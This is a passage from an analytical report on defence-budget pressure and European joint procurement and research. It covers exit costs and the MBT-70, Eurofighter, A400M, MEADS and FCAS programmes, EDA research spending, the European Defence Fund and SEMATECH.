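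People within one government may also want different things. Vagt and colleagues, summarising Moravcsik's work, write that defence ministries generally prefer competitively priced equipment that is already on the market, while prime ministers also care about growth and employment. Firms that expect to export successfully favour national projects, while weaker firms favour joint ones, which give them work they might not win alone. So the effect of a budget cut may depend on who has most influence. Ministers who can resist their arms companies are freer to choose the cheapest option, and political scientists whom Vagt and colleagues cite think such resistance is easier in Britain than in France.

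The cheapest option may be to buy abroad. Moravcsik estimated around 1990 that longer production runs gave American manufacturers a cost advantage of 20% to 50% over European ones. A ministry that buys a finished aircraft also avoids the risk that development will go over budget. But it then depends on a foreign supplier and gives up much of the domestic investment. National programmes can lose out to foreign products too. Britain abandoned its own Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft in 2010 and later bought from Boeing.

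A credible foreign alternative also gives a ministry bargaining power. West Germany threatened to buy American equipment during negotiations over both the Tornado and its planned successor, according to Moravcsik. A ministry that talks about leaving during a budget crisis may really want a smaller bill or more work for its country's companies.

### A worked exit decision

Suppose a ministry belongs to the four-country programme in the table above. It has paid €2 billion of its €5 billion share of development and owes the remaining €3 billion in five yearly payments of €600 million. If it leaves now, its termination liability is €1.8 billion, payable over two years. These figures are invented, except those that follow from the cost estimates already given.

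The €2 billion the ministry has already spent should not affect its decision, because it cannot get the money back. If it no longer wants the aircraft, leaving saves it €1.2 billion in development costs. But it would pay €900 million instead of €600 million in each of the first two years, and the savings would come only in years three to five. A ministry that needs to cut spending immediately would make its problem worse by leaving, even though it would save money in the end. The Pentagon made a similar calculation over MEADS.

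If the ministry still needs aircraft, it also has to compare the cost of staying in the programme with the cost of buying replacements. For example, its share of the joint aircraft might cost €6 billion to produce, while a comparable foreign fleet would cost €7.5 billion.

| Choice | Termination liability | Development still to pay | Aircraft | Total from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | None | €3 billion | €6 billion | €9 billion |
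| Leave and buy abroad | €1.8 billion | None | €7.5 billion | €9.3 billion |
| Leave and develop alone | €1.8 billion | €10 billion | €7.3 billion | €19.1 billion |
| Leave and buy nothing | €1.8 billion | None | None | €1.8 billion |

Each national aircraft costs more to produce than a joint one because the order is only a quarter of the size. A ministry might save some of the €10 billion by reusing what it learned in the joint programme, but it would need to save more than €10 billion for the national option to match the cost of staying. A tight budget makes that option harder to afford. Ministries that leave an expensive joint programme because of budget cuts are therefore more likely to buy abroad or go without than to start a national project.

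The choice between staying and buying abroad is much closer. Leaving is cheaper if the termination liability plus the price of the replacement is less than the remaining cost of staying, which in this example means a liability below €1.5 billion.

A ministry that wants the equipment also has less and less reason to leave as development proceeds. Before signing, the ministry would have compared €7.5 billion for the foreign aircraft with €11 billion for the joint programme, and would have had no liability. Once it has paid its full share of development, it needs only another €6 billion for the joint aircraft, so buying abroad would cost more even if it could leave for free.

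Exit terms as strict as those of MEADS can make leaving pointless, because a partner that leaves before the agreed date saves nothing on the current phase. But Heuninckx explains that governments often negotiate separate memoranda for development, production and support, so nobody knows each partner's full commitment at the start. A ministry can then decline to sign the next memorandum without breaking the current one. OCCAR encourages governments to sign a single memorandum for the whole programme, which should give them fewer chances to leave between phases.

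The ministry can also stay and order fewer aircraft. Cutting its order by a third saves it nearly €2 billion. The smaller total order raises the price for everyone, and on the estimates above the other three partners together pay between €200 million and €500 million more. Ordering fewer is often easier than leaving, because the ministry still gets some aircraft and avoids a public break with its allies. Heuninckx notes that governments can usually change their quantities at each stage of production. However, their partners may then demand a new division of work, which can delay the next stage.

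### Why the effect might come years later

These incentives could produce the delayed effect suggested by the European spending data. Ministries keep paying for programmes already under way because signed contracts are expensive to leave, but they can postpone a new programme at almost no immediate cost. Spending in a new programme's first years goes mostly to design work, which costs much less per year than production. Postponing the programme therefore makes little difference to total spending until the year when production would have begun. This explanation is inferred from how joint contracts work and still needs testing.

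To illustrate the delay, suppose ministries spend €100 billion a year on equipment and start one joint programme every year. Each programme costs €1 billion a year for four years of design, then €4 billion a year for four years of production. In a normal year, eight programmes are under way and together cost €20 billion, so the joint share is 20%.

Suppose equipment spending falls to €85 billion for four years. During that time, ministries start joint programmes at half the usual rate but honour every contract they have already signed. In year five, both spending and the number of new programmes return to normal.

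| Year | Equipment spending | Joint spending | Joint share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | €100 billion | €20 billion | 20% |
| Year 1 of the cuts | €85 billion | €19.5 billion | 23% |
| Year 4 of the cuts | €85 billion | €18 billion | 21% |
| Year 5, budget restored | €100 billion | €16.5 billion | 16.5% |
| Year 8 | €100 billion | €12 billion | 12% |
| Year 12 | €100 billion | €20 billion | 20% |

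The joint share rises at first because the cuts fall mainly on national purchases. It drops after the budget has recovered and is lowest four years after the cuts end. Anyone comparing budgets and joint spending in the same year would conclude that ministries cooperate more when their budgets are low, although in this example the cuts reduced cooperation.

The European figures match this pattern only partly. The collaborative share peaked in 2011, during the cuts, and was low again in 2018-20. But the hypothesis does not easily explain the low of 2013, because few systems that governments might have started designing in 2009 would have been in production by then. Missing reports, smaller orders or the end of older programmes could have contributed to the 2013 fall. The share could also have fallen in the growth years because ministries increased national purchases faster than joint ones.

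Giegerich, by contrast, expected any increase in cooperation to come after the immediate crisis, once governments had time to plan. Vagt and colleagues offer some support for this. Their impression was that new European joint projects had reached a record rate by 2018, but they had not compared the rate systematically with earlier decades, and many of the projects were still only announcements. If governments signed contracts for them, the lag hypothesis would predict a rise in joint spending as the equipment reached production.

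Testing the hypothesis would require a list of joint and national programmes with the date governments signed each phase, the planned payments, and any later withdrawals or changes in orders. Researchers could then check whether governments started fewer joint programmes during the cuts, and whether the drop was larger than for national ones. If the hypothesis is right, joint spending on ready-made equipment such as ammunition should respond quickly, while spending on newly designed aircraft should respond years later. Withdrawals should be most common before the first signature and between phases, when leaving costs least.

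The hypothesis would be wrong if ministries kept signing new joint programmes at the usual rate during the cuts, or if joint spending fell mainly because they broke existing contracts. The best comparison would be between countries that cut their budgets at different times. Even good records might not settle the question. Heuninckx reports 59 European joint programmes from the end of the Second World War to the start of the twenty-first century. That is about one a year, so halving the rate for four years would mean only two fewer programmes.

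## What happened to joint weapons programmes whose partners ran short of money?

Germany tried to leave the Eurofighter programme in 1992, and by 2010 the A400M transport aircraft was far over budget. In both cases the partners kept the programme and bought fewer aircraft. Two other programmes broke up, the American, German and Italian air-defence system MEADS and the American and West German tank MBT-70, which was developed in the 1960s. In each, at least one partner already had a serviceable weapon it could use instead.

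A ministry can run short because its budget falls or because a programme costs more than planned. Germany tried to leave the Eurofighter programme while its defence budget was falling. In the other three cases the problems began with rising programme costs, although the A400M and MEADS crises came just as governments were looking for savings after the 2008 financial crash.

### The MBT-70 tank

In August 1963 the United States and West Germany agreed to develop a single main battle tank for both armies. They expected development to cost $80 million to $100 million, which they would split equally, and set a production deadline of December 1969. Either country could leave on two months' notice. The US Army had hoped for a new tank by 1965 and accepted the later date only because of this exit clause, according to McNaugher's *Collaborative Development of Main Battle Tanks* (1981), a RAND history.

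West Germany was in less of a hurry because its own Leopard 1 was about to enter production, and the army would not need another new tank until about 1975. McNaugher suggests the German government may have joined the programme to learn from American technology, or simply to please an important ally.

The two armies also expected to fight differently. American officers wanted to hit enemy tanks from 2,000 or 3,000 metres away with a guided missile, the Shillelagh. German officers expected to fight at around 1,000 metres or less, where an ordinary gun was accurate enough. They wanted a tank light enough for the small bridges on German secondary roads. They also wanted it to protect its crew from radiation, which American engineers thought hardly worth attempting. The negotiators settled many of these differences by putting both sides' demands into the design. For example, the American launcher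 now had to fire shells as well as missiles.

Parts of this design were very hard to build. Dropping them would have meant renegotiating the whole agreement, including how work was divided between the two countries' firms, so the partners developed alternatives in parallel. Germany worked on its own 120mm gun and diesel engine, while the Americans worked on a turbine engine. Small disagreements also took up time, and the choice between inches and metric measurements went all the way to ministers.

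The estimated cost of development rose to $138 million in 1965, $200 million in 1966 and $300 million in 1968. Germany's defence ministry received money for such projects in five-year blocks and found it hard to get more. The partners first responded by changing how they split the cost. In 1965 the United States agreed to pay $85 million of the $138 million, and when the estimate reached $300 million the ministers had to negotiate another split.

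By 1968 Germany had most of the components for its own tank. The joint MBT-70 prototypes were too heavy and too wide for the bridges the German army wanted to use. In April 1969 Germany announced it would design a different tank, and joint funding ended. It still planned to buy some MBT-70s, but dropped that plan after the United States formally ended joint development in January 1970.

Germany went on to build the Leopard 2. The United States tried to turn the MBT-70 into a simpler national tank, the XM-803. The army expected each one to cost between $850,000 and $1 million, and Congress cancelled it in December 1971. The army started again with the XM-1, later called the M1 Abrams. The United States had spent $305 million on the MBT-70 and XM-803, and Germany had spent about $100 million on the MBT-70.

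Congress objected to the cost and complexity of the XM-803, a purely American tank, just as it had objected to the joint one. This is a reason not to blame cooperation for everything that went wrong. But the XM-803 had inherited the joint design, and McNaugher considers it impossible to separate the cost of collaborating from the cost of building such an ambitious tank.

The two countries kept working together on tanks. In 1974 they agreed to test the Leopard 2 in the United States and to look for components they could exchange. The US Army preferred its own tank, and officials close to the XM-1 told GAO that each Leopard would cost about $50,000 more. But sharing a gun required much less agreement than sharing a whole tank, and in 1978 the army chose the German 120mm gun for later versions of the XM-1.

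### The Eurofighter and Germany's attempt to leave

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain had spent seven years and about £5 billion developing the Eurofighter when Germany's defence minister, Volker Rühe, announced in mid-1992 that his country would not take part in production. The Los Angeles Times, in *Germany Pulls Out of Fighter Project* (1992), called the aircraft the first major victim of the cost of German unification and reported that Germany's defence budget would probably fall by 2.5% that year. Germany also no longer faced the Soviet threat that the partners had designed the aircraft to meet.

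Malcolm Rifkind, the British defence secretary, accepted that Germany had a legal right to stay out of production. But he told Parliament that it would still have to pay about £1 billion towards finishing development, according to Hansard (1992), the official record of parliamentary debates.

Rifkind presented this £1 billion as another reason for Germany to stay. But Germany owed the money whether it stayed or left, so the amount should not have affected its decision.

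Rühe proposed a new, cheaper aircraft instead. Rifkind argued that redesigning the airframe, engine and equipment would waste most of the work already done, add at least 20% to the price and delay the aircraft by up to eight years. He had put the delay at up to five years in another Hansard exchange a week earlier. He was trying to keep Germany in the programme, so these estimates may well be too high.

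Buying an existing aircraft instead also had drawbacks. In a written reply in Hansard, the British government estimated that the American F-22 could cost up to three times as much as the Eurofighter. It judged the F-16 and the Swedish Gripen cheaper but much less capable, and the French Rafale no cheaper. Germany might have accepted a less capable aircraft than Britain would. But Rifkind said Rühe had no clear idea what to buy instead, and that Germany might end up buying Eurofighters from the other three partners at a higher price.

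In August the four governments commissioned two studies. According to Hansard, one found that large savings were possible in the industrial plan. In the other, the chiefs of staff reconsidered what the aircraft had to do. On 10 December the four ministers agreed to continue with a modified version called Eurofighter 2000. They changed the design partly to make it "affordable to all four partner nations", a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1993).

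The partners kept the main performance requirements but reviewed the equipment the aircraft would carry. They also slowed development and delayed the first British deliveries until 2000, according to a later answer in Hansard. Rifkind had already suggested that each country could choose the components its own air force needed. Rühe got a cheaper specification and more time to pay, though not a new aircraft.

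Germany most likely changed its mind because it still needed a fighter and had found no cheaper way to get one. German companies also wanted the work. Much of the evidence for this comes from British ministers, who had a strong interest in saying that leaving the programme made no sense.

Delaying the programme by two years and reducing the German specification cost Germany DM375 million, or about $270 million at the time. Parliament's budget committee rejected the payment twice before approving it, FlightGlobal reported. Barrie, writing for the same outlet, reported that a critical report by Germany's federal auditors also delayed the agreement that put the 1992 changes into effect. Slowing a programme reduces this year's bill, but companies have to pay their engineers and keep their factories open for longer.

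The partners later made much larger savings by ordering fewer aircraft. In the late 1990s they planned to buy 620: 232 for Britain, 180 for Germany, 121 for Italy and 87 for Spain, according to The Independent. By 2011 they had contracted for 472, nearly a quarter fewer. Britain bought 160, and Germany had received 143 by the end of its original programme, Janes reported.

Buying fewer aircraft did not save a proportionate amount of money. Britain cut its order by 30%, but the cost of each aircraft, including development, rose by 75%, according to the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011). Development costs had more than doubled to £6.7 billion, which Britain had to pay however many aircraft it bought. Development therefore cost £42 million for each of the 160 aircraft, rather than the £29 million it would have cost for each of 232.

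British costs rose by £3.5 billion. The auditors attributed £2.2 billion of this largely to inefficient collaborative arrangements, obligations to the other partners and complicated technology. They did not separate these causes, so the cost of cooperation alone is unclear. Money was one reason for the smaller order. The defence ministry gave another, saying the aircraft had become more capable than first planned, so the air force could do its job with fewer of them.

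All four countries stayed, but important decisions needed unanimous consent, and some upgrades took up to seven years to agree and deliver. The National Audit Office still concluded that buying expensive equipment jointly was a sensible way to save money when budgets are tight, as long as the partners could make decisions quickly enough.

### The A400M transport aircraft

In 2003 Germany, France, Britain, Spain, Turkey, Belgium and Luxembourg ordered 180 A400M military transport aircraft for about €20 billion. The contract, which OCCAR managed, covered both development and production, so the governments had no separate production agreement they could decline to sign, as Germany had for the Eurofighter.

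By early 2010 the A400M was about three years late. The trade publication AIN reported a possible cost overrun of 40%, or around €8 billion (*A400M understanding reached EADS declares loss*, 2010). The contract required the manufacturer, EADS (now Airbus), to compensate its customers for delays. The governments could have insisted on the original terms, but a manufacturer losing billions might not have been able to deliver.

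They agreed on a rescue in March 2010. In the terms listed in Airbus Group's *Customer nations and EADS come to principle agreement on A400M* (2010), the governments would:

- raise the contract price by €2 billion;
- give up their claims to compensation for the delays so far;
- provide another €1.5 billion in return for a share of future export sales;
- make some payments earlier than planned, between 2010 and 2014.

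The €2 billion increase is about 10% of the original price, or a quarter of the possible overrun. EADS would have to absorb most of the rest.

Germany objected strongly to the €1.5 billion. Bruxelles2's *The A400M comes out of the tunnel* (2010) reported that Germany held that "a contract is a contract" and opposed any form of state aid to the company. The partners resolved this by treating the money as an advance that EADS would repay through a levy on each aircraft it exported. France contributed €400 million and Spain €250 million.

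The earlier payments came at a bad time for some customers. Britain's defence ministry was slowing other projects to reduce its immediate bills. According to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2010* (2010), these delays and unrealistic budgeting added £3.3 billion to the cost of the 15 largest defence projects in a single year.

Countries could cut the total A400M order by up to ten aircraft, FlightGlobal reported, and Germany and Britain used the whole allowance. Germany went from 60 aircraft to 53, according to AIN's *A400M Flight Tests–and Negotiations–Continue* (2010), and Britain from 25 to 22. They took fewer aircraft instead of paying their full share of the price increase. Bob Ainsworth, the British defence secretary, told Parliament that the cut was to adjust for the programme's higher costs, according to Domain-b's *UK reduces order size of A400M military freighters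 to adjust costs* (2010).

The original price averaged €111 million per aircraft. If the partners paid €22 billion for the remaining 170, the average rose 16% to €129 million. If the value of the ten aircraft cut from the order counted towards the extra €2 billion, the increase was closer to 11%. Neither figure includes the €1.5 billion advance.

None of the seven governments left the programme. They and EADS took another year to turn the rescue into a binding contract, which they signed in Seville in April 2011, according to Defaiya's *A400M Contract Amendment Signed* (2011).

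South Africa, an export customer, did leave the A400M programme, cancelling its order for eight aircraft in November 2009 because of rising costs and delays. It was outside the seven-country contract and had much less industrial work at stake than France, Germany or Spain, so the same problems gave it a stronger reason to leave.

The 2010 rescue did not end the A400M's financial trouble. Airforce Technology reported that Airbus and OCCAR later revised the contract again after problems with the aircraft's defensive systems and refuelling equipment. Airbus then took a €1.2 billion charge in its 2019 accounts. Osborne, in *Airbus Pays High Price for A400M Export Assumptions*, linked the charge to the company's expectations of export sales. Repayment of the governments' €1.5 billion also depended on exports, so weak sales would delay or reduce it.

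### MEADS after the American decision

The United States paid 58% of the cost of the MEADS development phase that began in 2004, Germany 25% and Italy 17%, according to Lockheed Martin's *MEADS International Awarded 3 Billion System Development Contract* (2004). By early 2011 the United States had spent about $1.5 billion, and Germany and Italy together more than $1 billion, the U.S. Department of Defense testified that March.

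In February 2011 the Pentagon decided to finish developing MEADS but not to buy it. The United States could do without the system because its army already had Patriot missiles. MEADS would have defended a larger area than Patriot and covered every direction at once, and its supporters expected it to be cheaper to run, according to *$2B Plus Cost Rise Doomed MEADS* (2011).

The same article put the possible cost of terminating the programme at up to $1 billion, compared with the $804 million the United States still had to pay to finish development.

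In November 2011 the three governments amended the contract to pay for two tests of whether MEADS could shoot down targets in flight. According to Lockheed Martin's *National Armaments Directors Approve MEADS Program Continuation Plan* (2011), the governments stayed within the spending limit set in 2004.

Congress was less willing to pay for a weapon the army did not intend to use. It provided $390 million for 2012 and told the Pentagon to persuade Germany and Italy to end the programme or complete it within that sum. The Pentagon then asked for another $400.9 million for 2013. By then it estimated that withdrawing would cost $348 million, according to the trade paper SpaceNews, so finishing would cost only about $53 million more than leaving. The House of Representatives and the Senate's armed services committee still voted against the money, citing cost overruns and tight budgets.

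Germany's defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, wrote to his American counterpart in July to warn of "unintended consequences". According to Defense Daily's *German Defense Minister Sees Consequences If MEADS Funding Lost*, he called completing this phase of MEADS essential to his country's future air defence. Germany and Italy then sent their letter of protest when the 2013 money failed to arrive. Congress provided most of that money in March 2013, and the partners completed the tests.

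The episode shows that a legislature that approves spending one year at a time may refuse to fund a multi-year commitment, even when the defence ministry has signed an agreement with strict exit terms. Those terms make refusal expensive, but they did not stop members of Congress from attempting it in this case.

Germany and Italy could have continued without the United States, but at a much higher cost. If they had split the full cost in proportion to their development shares, Germany's part would have risen from 25% to 60% and Italy's from 17% to 40%. Losing the American production order would also have made each unit more expensive.

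In 2015 Germany chose MEADS as the basis for its own new air-defence system, but it later abandoned that plan and modernised its Patriots instead. Neither Germany nor Italy brought the complete system into service. The exit terms had kept the partners together long enough to finish the prototypes, but the partners never bought the system jointly.

### FCAS, a break-up while budgets were growing

France, Germany and Spain gave up their joint fighter in June 2026, even though European defence spending was rising fast. The fighter was the centrepiece of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which also included accompanying drones and a "combat cloud", a network connecting all the aircraft. The fighter's cancellation suggests that joint programmes can break up even without a shortage of money.

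Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale, and Airbus had quarrelled over leadership for years. In 2019 they agreed that Dassault would lead work on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the combat cloud. After Spain joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries. Dassault insisted on effective control of the fighter's development, while Airbus and German industry resisted losing influence over decisions, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*, which summarised a report by the aviation site AeroTime. The companies also disagreed about how to divide the work and who would own the technology.

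A German official told the news agency AFP that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had concluded on 8 June 2026 that the companies would never agree to build the fighter jet together (Space War, *Spain says end of joint fighter jet project 'worrying for Europe'*). Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026) noted that the split came eight years after Airbus and Dassault shook hands on the project at the Berlin air show.

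The governments had wanted different aircraft. France needed a fighter that could land on an aircraft carrier and carry nuclear weapons, and Germany required neither. Yet both the Spanish and German defence ministers blamed the companies. Spain's Margarita Robles complained that industry's interests had come before Europe's security, and in November Germany's Boris Pistorius denied that governments were responsible. But Pistorius admitted that the project had begun with too little attention to its organisation and contracts, which are largely matters for governments.

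The MBT-70 had similar trouble. Its American and German managers shared authority equally and had to negotiate every decision. McNaugher thought a single manager with the power to impose compromises might have helped, but he doubted that countries would hand over so much control of an important weapon. FCAS put one company in charge of the fighter, and the partners then disputed how much power that company had.

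Since the break-up, France has been developing its own fighter. Germany has ruled out doing the same because its companies say they cannot build one alone, Presse Augsburg's *Pistorius will Kampfjet-Entscheidung bis Ende März 2027* reported. Airbus and seven German companies formed a consortium within days of the split, Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026) reported, but they would need foreign partners.

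Germany may instead join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter. In October, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Germany a place, according to finanzen.at's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026). Pistorius worries that admitting a new partner would delay the aircraft. All three members would also have to agree. He expects to choose between GCAP and an Airbus-led project by the end of March 2027.

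Spain needs a new fighter by the early 2040s. The head of Airbus in Spain said the company was working with the Spanish government on a new project that would require several countries, according to El Español's *Airbus revela que trabaja con Defensa en un nuevo proyecto de caza* (2026). Work on the combat cloud and some other parts of FCAS continues. So far only France has replaced the joint fighter with a national one.

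FCAS is good evidence that partners can fall out over who does the work and who leads, even without a budget cut. Money may still have played a part. The three governments had different amounts to spend, and a larger defence budget may have made it easier for France to consider paying for a fighter alone.

### How the five programmes compare

For each programme, the table gives the position when the partners had to decide whether to continue.

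| Programme | Stage reached | Termination liability | Available alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBT-70 | Prototypes built | Probably small, since either partner could leave on two months' notice | Leopard 1 in Germany and M60 in the United States | Joint tank abandoned, then two national tanks |
| Eurofighter | Development well advanced, production not yet agreed | About £1 billion for Germany, owed even if it stayed | No comparable aircraft at a lower price, according to Britain | All four stayed and later bought 472 aircraft instead of 620 |
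| A400M | Test aircraft built, one contract for development and production | Manufacturer owed the governments compensation for delays | American C-130 and C-17, one smaller and one larger | All seven stayed, with ten fewer aircraft and €2 billion added to the price |
| MEADS | Design complete, prototypes under way | Up to $1 billion in 2011, $348 million in 2012 | Patriot | Development finished, no joint purchase |
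| FCAS fighter | Design, no demonstrator flown | Not made public | French national fighter, GCAP or a project led by Airbus | Joint fighter abandoned, combat cloud continues |

Progress alone did not keep partners together. The MBT-70 and the Eurofighter had both taken years of work, but only the Eurofighter survived. The programmes differed more in what partners could use instead. The American and German armies could manage with the tanks they had, and the United States could keep its Patriots, but Germany in 1992 needed a new fighter and had not found a cheaper one. FCAS fits this pattern less well, because Germany and Spain gave up the joint fighter without a replacement ready.

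Five programmes are too few to separate the effect of alternatives from that of exit terms, company rivalries or different military needs. These five are also well known, mostly because something went wrong and parliaments, auditors and journalists wrote about it. Joint programmes that finished quietly, or that governments dropped before anyone signed a contract, left fewer records. Two of the four programmes under financial pressure survived, but the survival rate among all such programmes could be quite different.

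## How did pooled defence research fare when money ran short?

European governments cut back their joint research as soon as defence budgets began to fall, and they did not restore it when budgets grew again. Joint projects' share of research and technology spending fell from 22% in 2008 to 16% in 2009, whereas the joint share of equipment purchases did not peak until 2011. Of all the European data, the research figures come closest to supporting the claim that ministries return to national programmes when money runs short, but they contradict the other half of the claim, that ministries pool more when budgets grow.

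### Joint research from 2005 to 2020

The European Defence Agency's research figures cover the same 26 countries as its equipment series, which exclude Britain. In these figures, the joint share for 2006 is 13%. When ministers set the 20% target, they had a figure of 9.6%, which was probably lower because it included Britain. The middle column of the table shows what ministries spent on all research and technology, joint and national.

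| Year | All research and technology as % of defence spending | European collaborative share of research and technology |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.0% | 12% |
| 2006 | 1.1% | 13% |
| 2007 | 1.1% | 18% |
| 2008 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 2009 | 1.1% | 16% |
| 2010 | 1.1% | 15% |
| 2011 | 1.1% | 16% |
| 2012 | 1.1% | 9% |
| 2013 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 2014 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 2015 | 0.8% | 13% |
| 2016 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 2017 | 0.9% | 10% |
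| 2018 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.9% | 8% |
| 2020 | 1.2% | 6% |

The joint share averaged 16% in 2005-08, 13% during the cuts of 2009-14 and 10% in the growth years that followed. If 2008, when the share peaked, is counted as a year of cuts, the first two averages are both about 14%.

In 2019 prices, joint research spending fell by more than two-thirds, from €458 million in 2008 to €141 million in 2019. Total research spending fell from about €2.1 billion to €1.7 billion, judging by the agency's shares and growth rates. The non-joint part, which ministries spent on national research and on work with partners outside the EU, was roughly €1.6 billion in both years, so nearly all of the decline fell on European joint projects.

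Missing reports may explain some of this decline, since only 12 governments reported joint research for 2019 and 15 for 2020. But the governments that did not report for 2019 would have had to spend about €235 million on joint research to bring that year's share up to the 22% of 2008. That seems unlikely, because it is far more than all the reporting governments spent, and the total did not rise when three more governments reported for 2020. The fall from 16% to 9% in 2012 is more doubtful, because one government did not report its joint equipment spending that year and may have left out its research too. The fall in 2009 came before these gaps became a serious problem.

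The joint share of research spending fell in 2020 even though governments had cut almost nothing. Total research spending rose by 46% that year to €2.5 billion, with two governments accounting for more than 90% of the increase, while joint spending stayed at €143 million.

The share of research money spent jointly also varied widely between countries. In 2020 six governments individually met the 20% target, and three of them spent more than half of their research money jointly. Those three must have had small research budgets, totalling less than €286 million, because otherwise their joint spending alone would have exceeded the European total. A small country with few laboratories has more to gain from other countries' research than a large one.

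### Why joint research was easier to cut

A ministry can let its pooled research projects expire and owe little or nothing for leaving. The benefits of the research may be more than a decade away. A research project also supports far fewer jobs than a fighter programme, so a minister who ends one can expect fewer complaints from companies and unions.

Projects also tend to last only a few years, so spending reacts faster to budget cuts. Suppose governments spend €400 million a year on joint projects that each last three years, with a third of the money coming up for renewal each year. If they replace only half of the projects that end, spending falls to about €333 million after one year and €200 million after three.

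The joint share actually fell faster than that in 2009, by more than a quarter. In this example, a fall that large would mean that four out of five expiring projects were not replaced. Several large projects may have ended together, or ministries may have delayed payments on work already under way.

However, ministries cut joint research much more than national research, which also takes years to produce results. Low exit costs and distant benefits do not explain this difference. One likely reason is that national research often takes place in laboratories with permanent staff, whom a ministry would have to move or dismiss. Another is that governments have to agree again each time a joint project ends. If a project has five partners and each is 80% likely to sign up again, there is only about a one-in-three chance that all five will. The others can continue if a partner leaves, but they must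 pay more or do less.

The European Defence Agency tried to reduce this problem with joint investment programmes, such as the €55 million force protection programme of 2007. Governments paid at the start into a common fund for a series of projects, so they did not have to negotiate the money for each one. Even if they had spent all of the €55 million in 2008, it would have been only 12% of that year's spending on joint research. When the money ran out, governments still had to decide whether to pay for another programme.

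Governments can resist paying for cooperation even when the cost is small. After 2010, Britain blocked increases to the European Defence Agency's budget for several years, keeping it at about €30 million a year. If Britain paid a fifth of that, a 10% increase would have cost it €600,000. British ministers were cutting budgets at home but were also wary of giving the EU a larger role in defence, so the freeze is weak evidence about the effect of tight budgets alone. The freeze also cannot explain the fall in joint research, because the agency's budget pays mostly for staff and studies, while governments fund joint research projects separately.

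### Paying from the EU budget

EU governments later began paying for joint research from the EU's common budget. They first tried this with the Preparatory Action on Defence Research, which had €90 million for 2017-19, then set up the much larger European Defence Fund in 2021.

The EU sets its main spending limits for seven years at a time. Within those limits, the Fund invites proposals each year from groups of companies and research institutes in several member states. A defence ministry short of money saves nothing by leaving a research project, because it does not pay for the project directly.

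The Fund also pays much of each grant early. In its spending estimates, the European Defence Agency assumes that a research project receives 55% of its grant at the start and 10% at the end, with the rest spread over the years between. On that basis, a three-year project with a €10 million grant would get €5.5 million at the start, leaving less for a later budget cut to take away.

The Fund's 2025 call offered €460 million for research and €605 million for developing equipment. The agency assumed the same amount of research money for 2026. Without adjusting for inflation, €460 million is more than three times what ministries reported spending on joint research in 2020 and about the same as they spent in 2008.

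But defence research as a whole has grown much faster. Ministries expected to spend €6.5 billion on research and technology in 2025, and the Fund's research call equalled only about 7% of that. Meeting the 20% target for joint research would take about €1.3 billion. The agency could not measure how close governments had come, because only nine had reported their joint research and the agency's figures relied on projections.

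Governments still have to negotiate the Fund's total every seven years, and the current budget runs out in 2027. The European Commission originally proposed about €13 billion for 2021-27, and in 2020, during the pandemic, governments agreed to about €8 billion. Several had wanted a smaller EU budget before the pandemic began, so the recession was not the only cause. A smaller Fund leaves less for projects in every member state, whereas a ministry that cuts its own research withdraws only one partner's money from the projects it supports.

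Ministries also have to help pay for the Fund's development projects. If a prototype costs €50 million and the EU grant covers €30 million, the participating ministries must pay the other €20 million from their national budgets, and a ministry whose budget has just been cut may not be able to pay its share. The Fund therefore protects early research better than the work that turns it into equipment.

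### How SEMATECH shared its costs

SEMATECH, an American research consortium for computer chips, shows what can happen when a large public funder stops paying. Fourteen companies founded it in 1987, after losing much of their market to Japanese competitors. The Defense Department feared that American weapons would depend on foreign chips, so it agreed to match the companies' contributions with up to $100 million a year. This gave SEMATECH about $200 million a year to improve chipmaking methods and machines.

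Each company paid dues of 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). These limits made membership relatively expensive for small companies.

| Company's annual chip sales | Annual dues | Dues as % of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% |

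GAO auditors interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside SEMATECH for *Federal Research* (1992). Most said their companies had stayed out mainly because they were too small to afford the minimum dues. Members also lent engineers to the consortium in Austin, Texas, typically for 6 to 30 months, and these engineers made up more than half of its technical staff.

A company could leave SEMATECH after giving two years' notice, which would give the other members time to plan. A company paying $5 million a year would owe another $10 million during that period. Its departure could also reduce the government's contribution, because public money could cover no more than half of SEMATECH's research costs. If members' dues fell from $100 million to $90 million, the government could add no more than $90 million, so the total budget would fall from $200 million to $180 million.

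### Why companies left SEMATECH

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later, according to Irwin and Klenow. Flamm and Wang date all three departures to 1992 in *SEMATECH Revisited*. The companies had joined to develop ways of making more advanced chips, and they objected to SEMATECH giving more and more of its budget to makers of chip-manufacturing equipment.

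SEMATECH had changed course after an internal study in 1989 found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which put those suppliers' survival at risk. By 1991 SEMATECH was spending more than 60% of its budget on developing and improving suppliers' equipment, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. It invested $75 million in GCA, an American maker of machines that print circuits onto chips, but the company still closed, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a review of the consortium's lessons by the think tank CSIS.

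The new approach also gave companies less reason to keep paying. Originally, equipment makers that SEMATECH helped could sell the resulting machines only to members for a year. Suppliers and non-members objected, and in late 1991 SEMATECH replaced this rule with a right for members to order first. That put members about six to nine months ahead of everyone else, so a company could leave, save its dues and buy the same machines a little later.

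Companies that stayed may have saved more than they paid. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed that better production had saved it $200 million to $300 million, according to a report that Irwin and Klenow cite. Irwin and Klenow compared members' research spending with that of other chip companies and estimated that SEMATECH let its members spend about $300 million a year less in total, because they no longer duplicated one another's work.

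If that estimate is right, leaving would have been a poor way for a company to save money, because the company would have had to pay for more research itself. But the comparison included only six of the 14 founders, and Flamm and Wang describe the effect as small and only marginally significant.

### After the federal money ended

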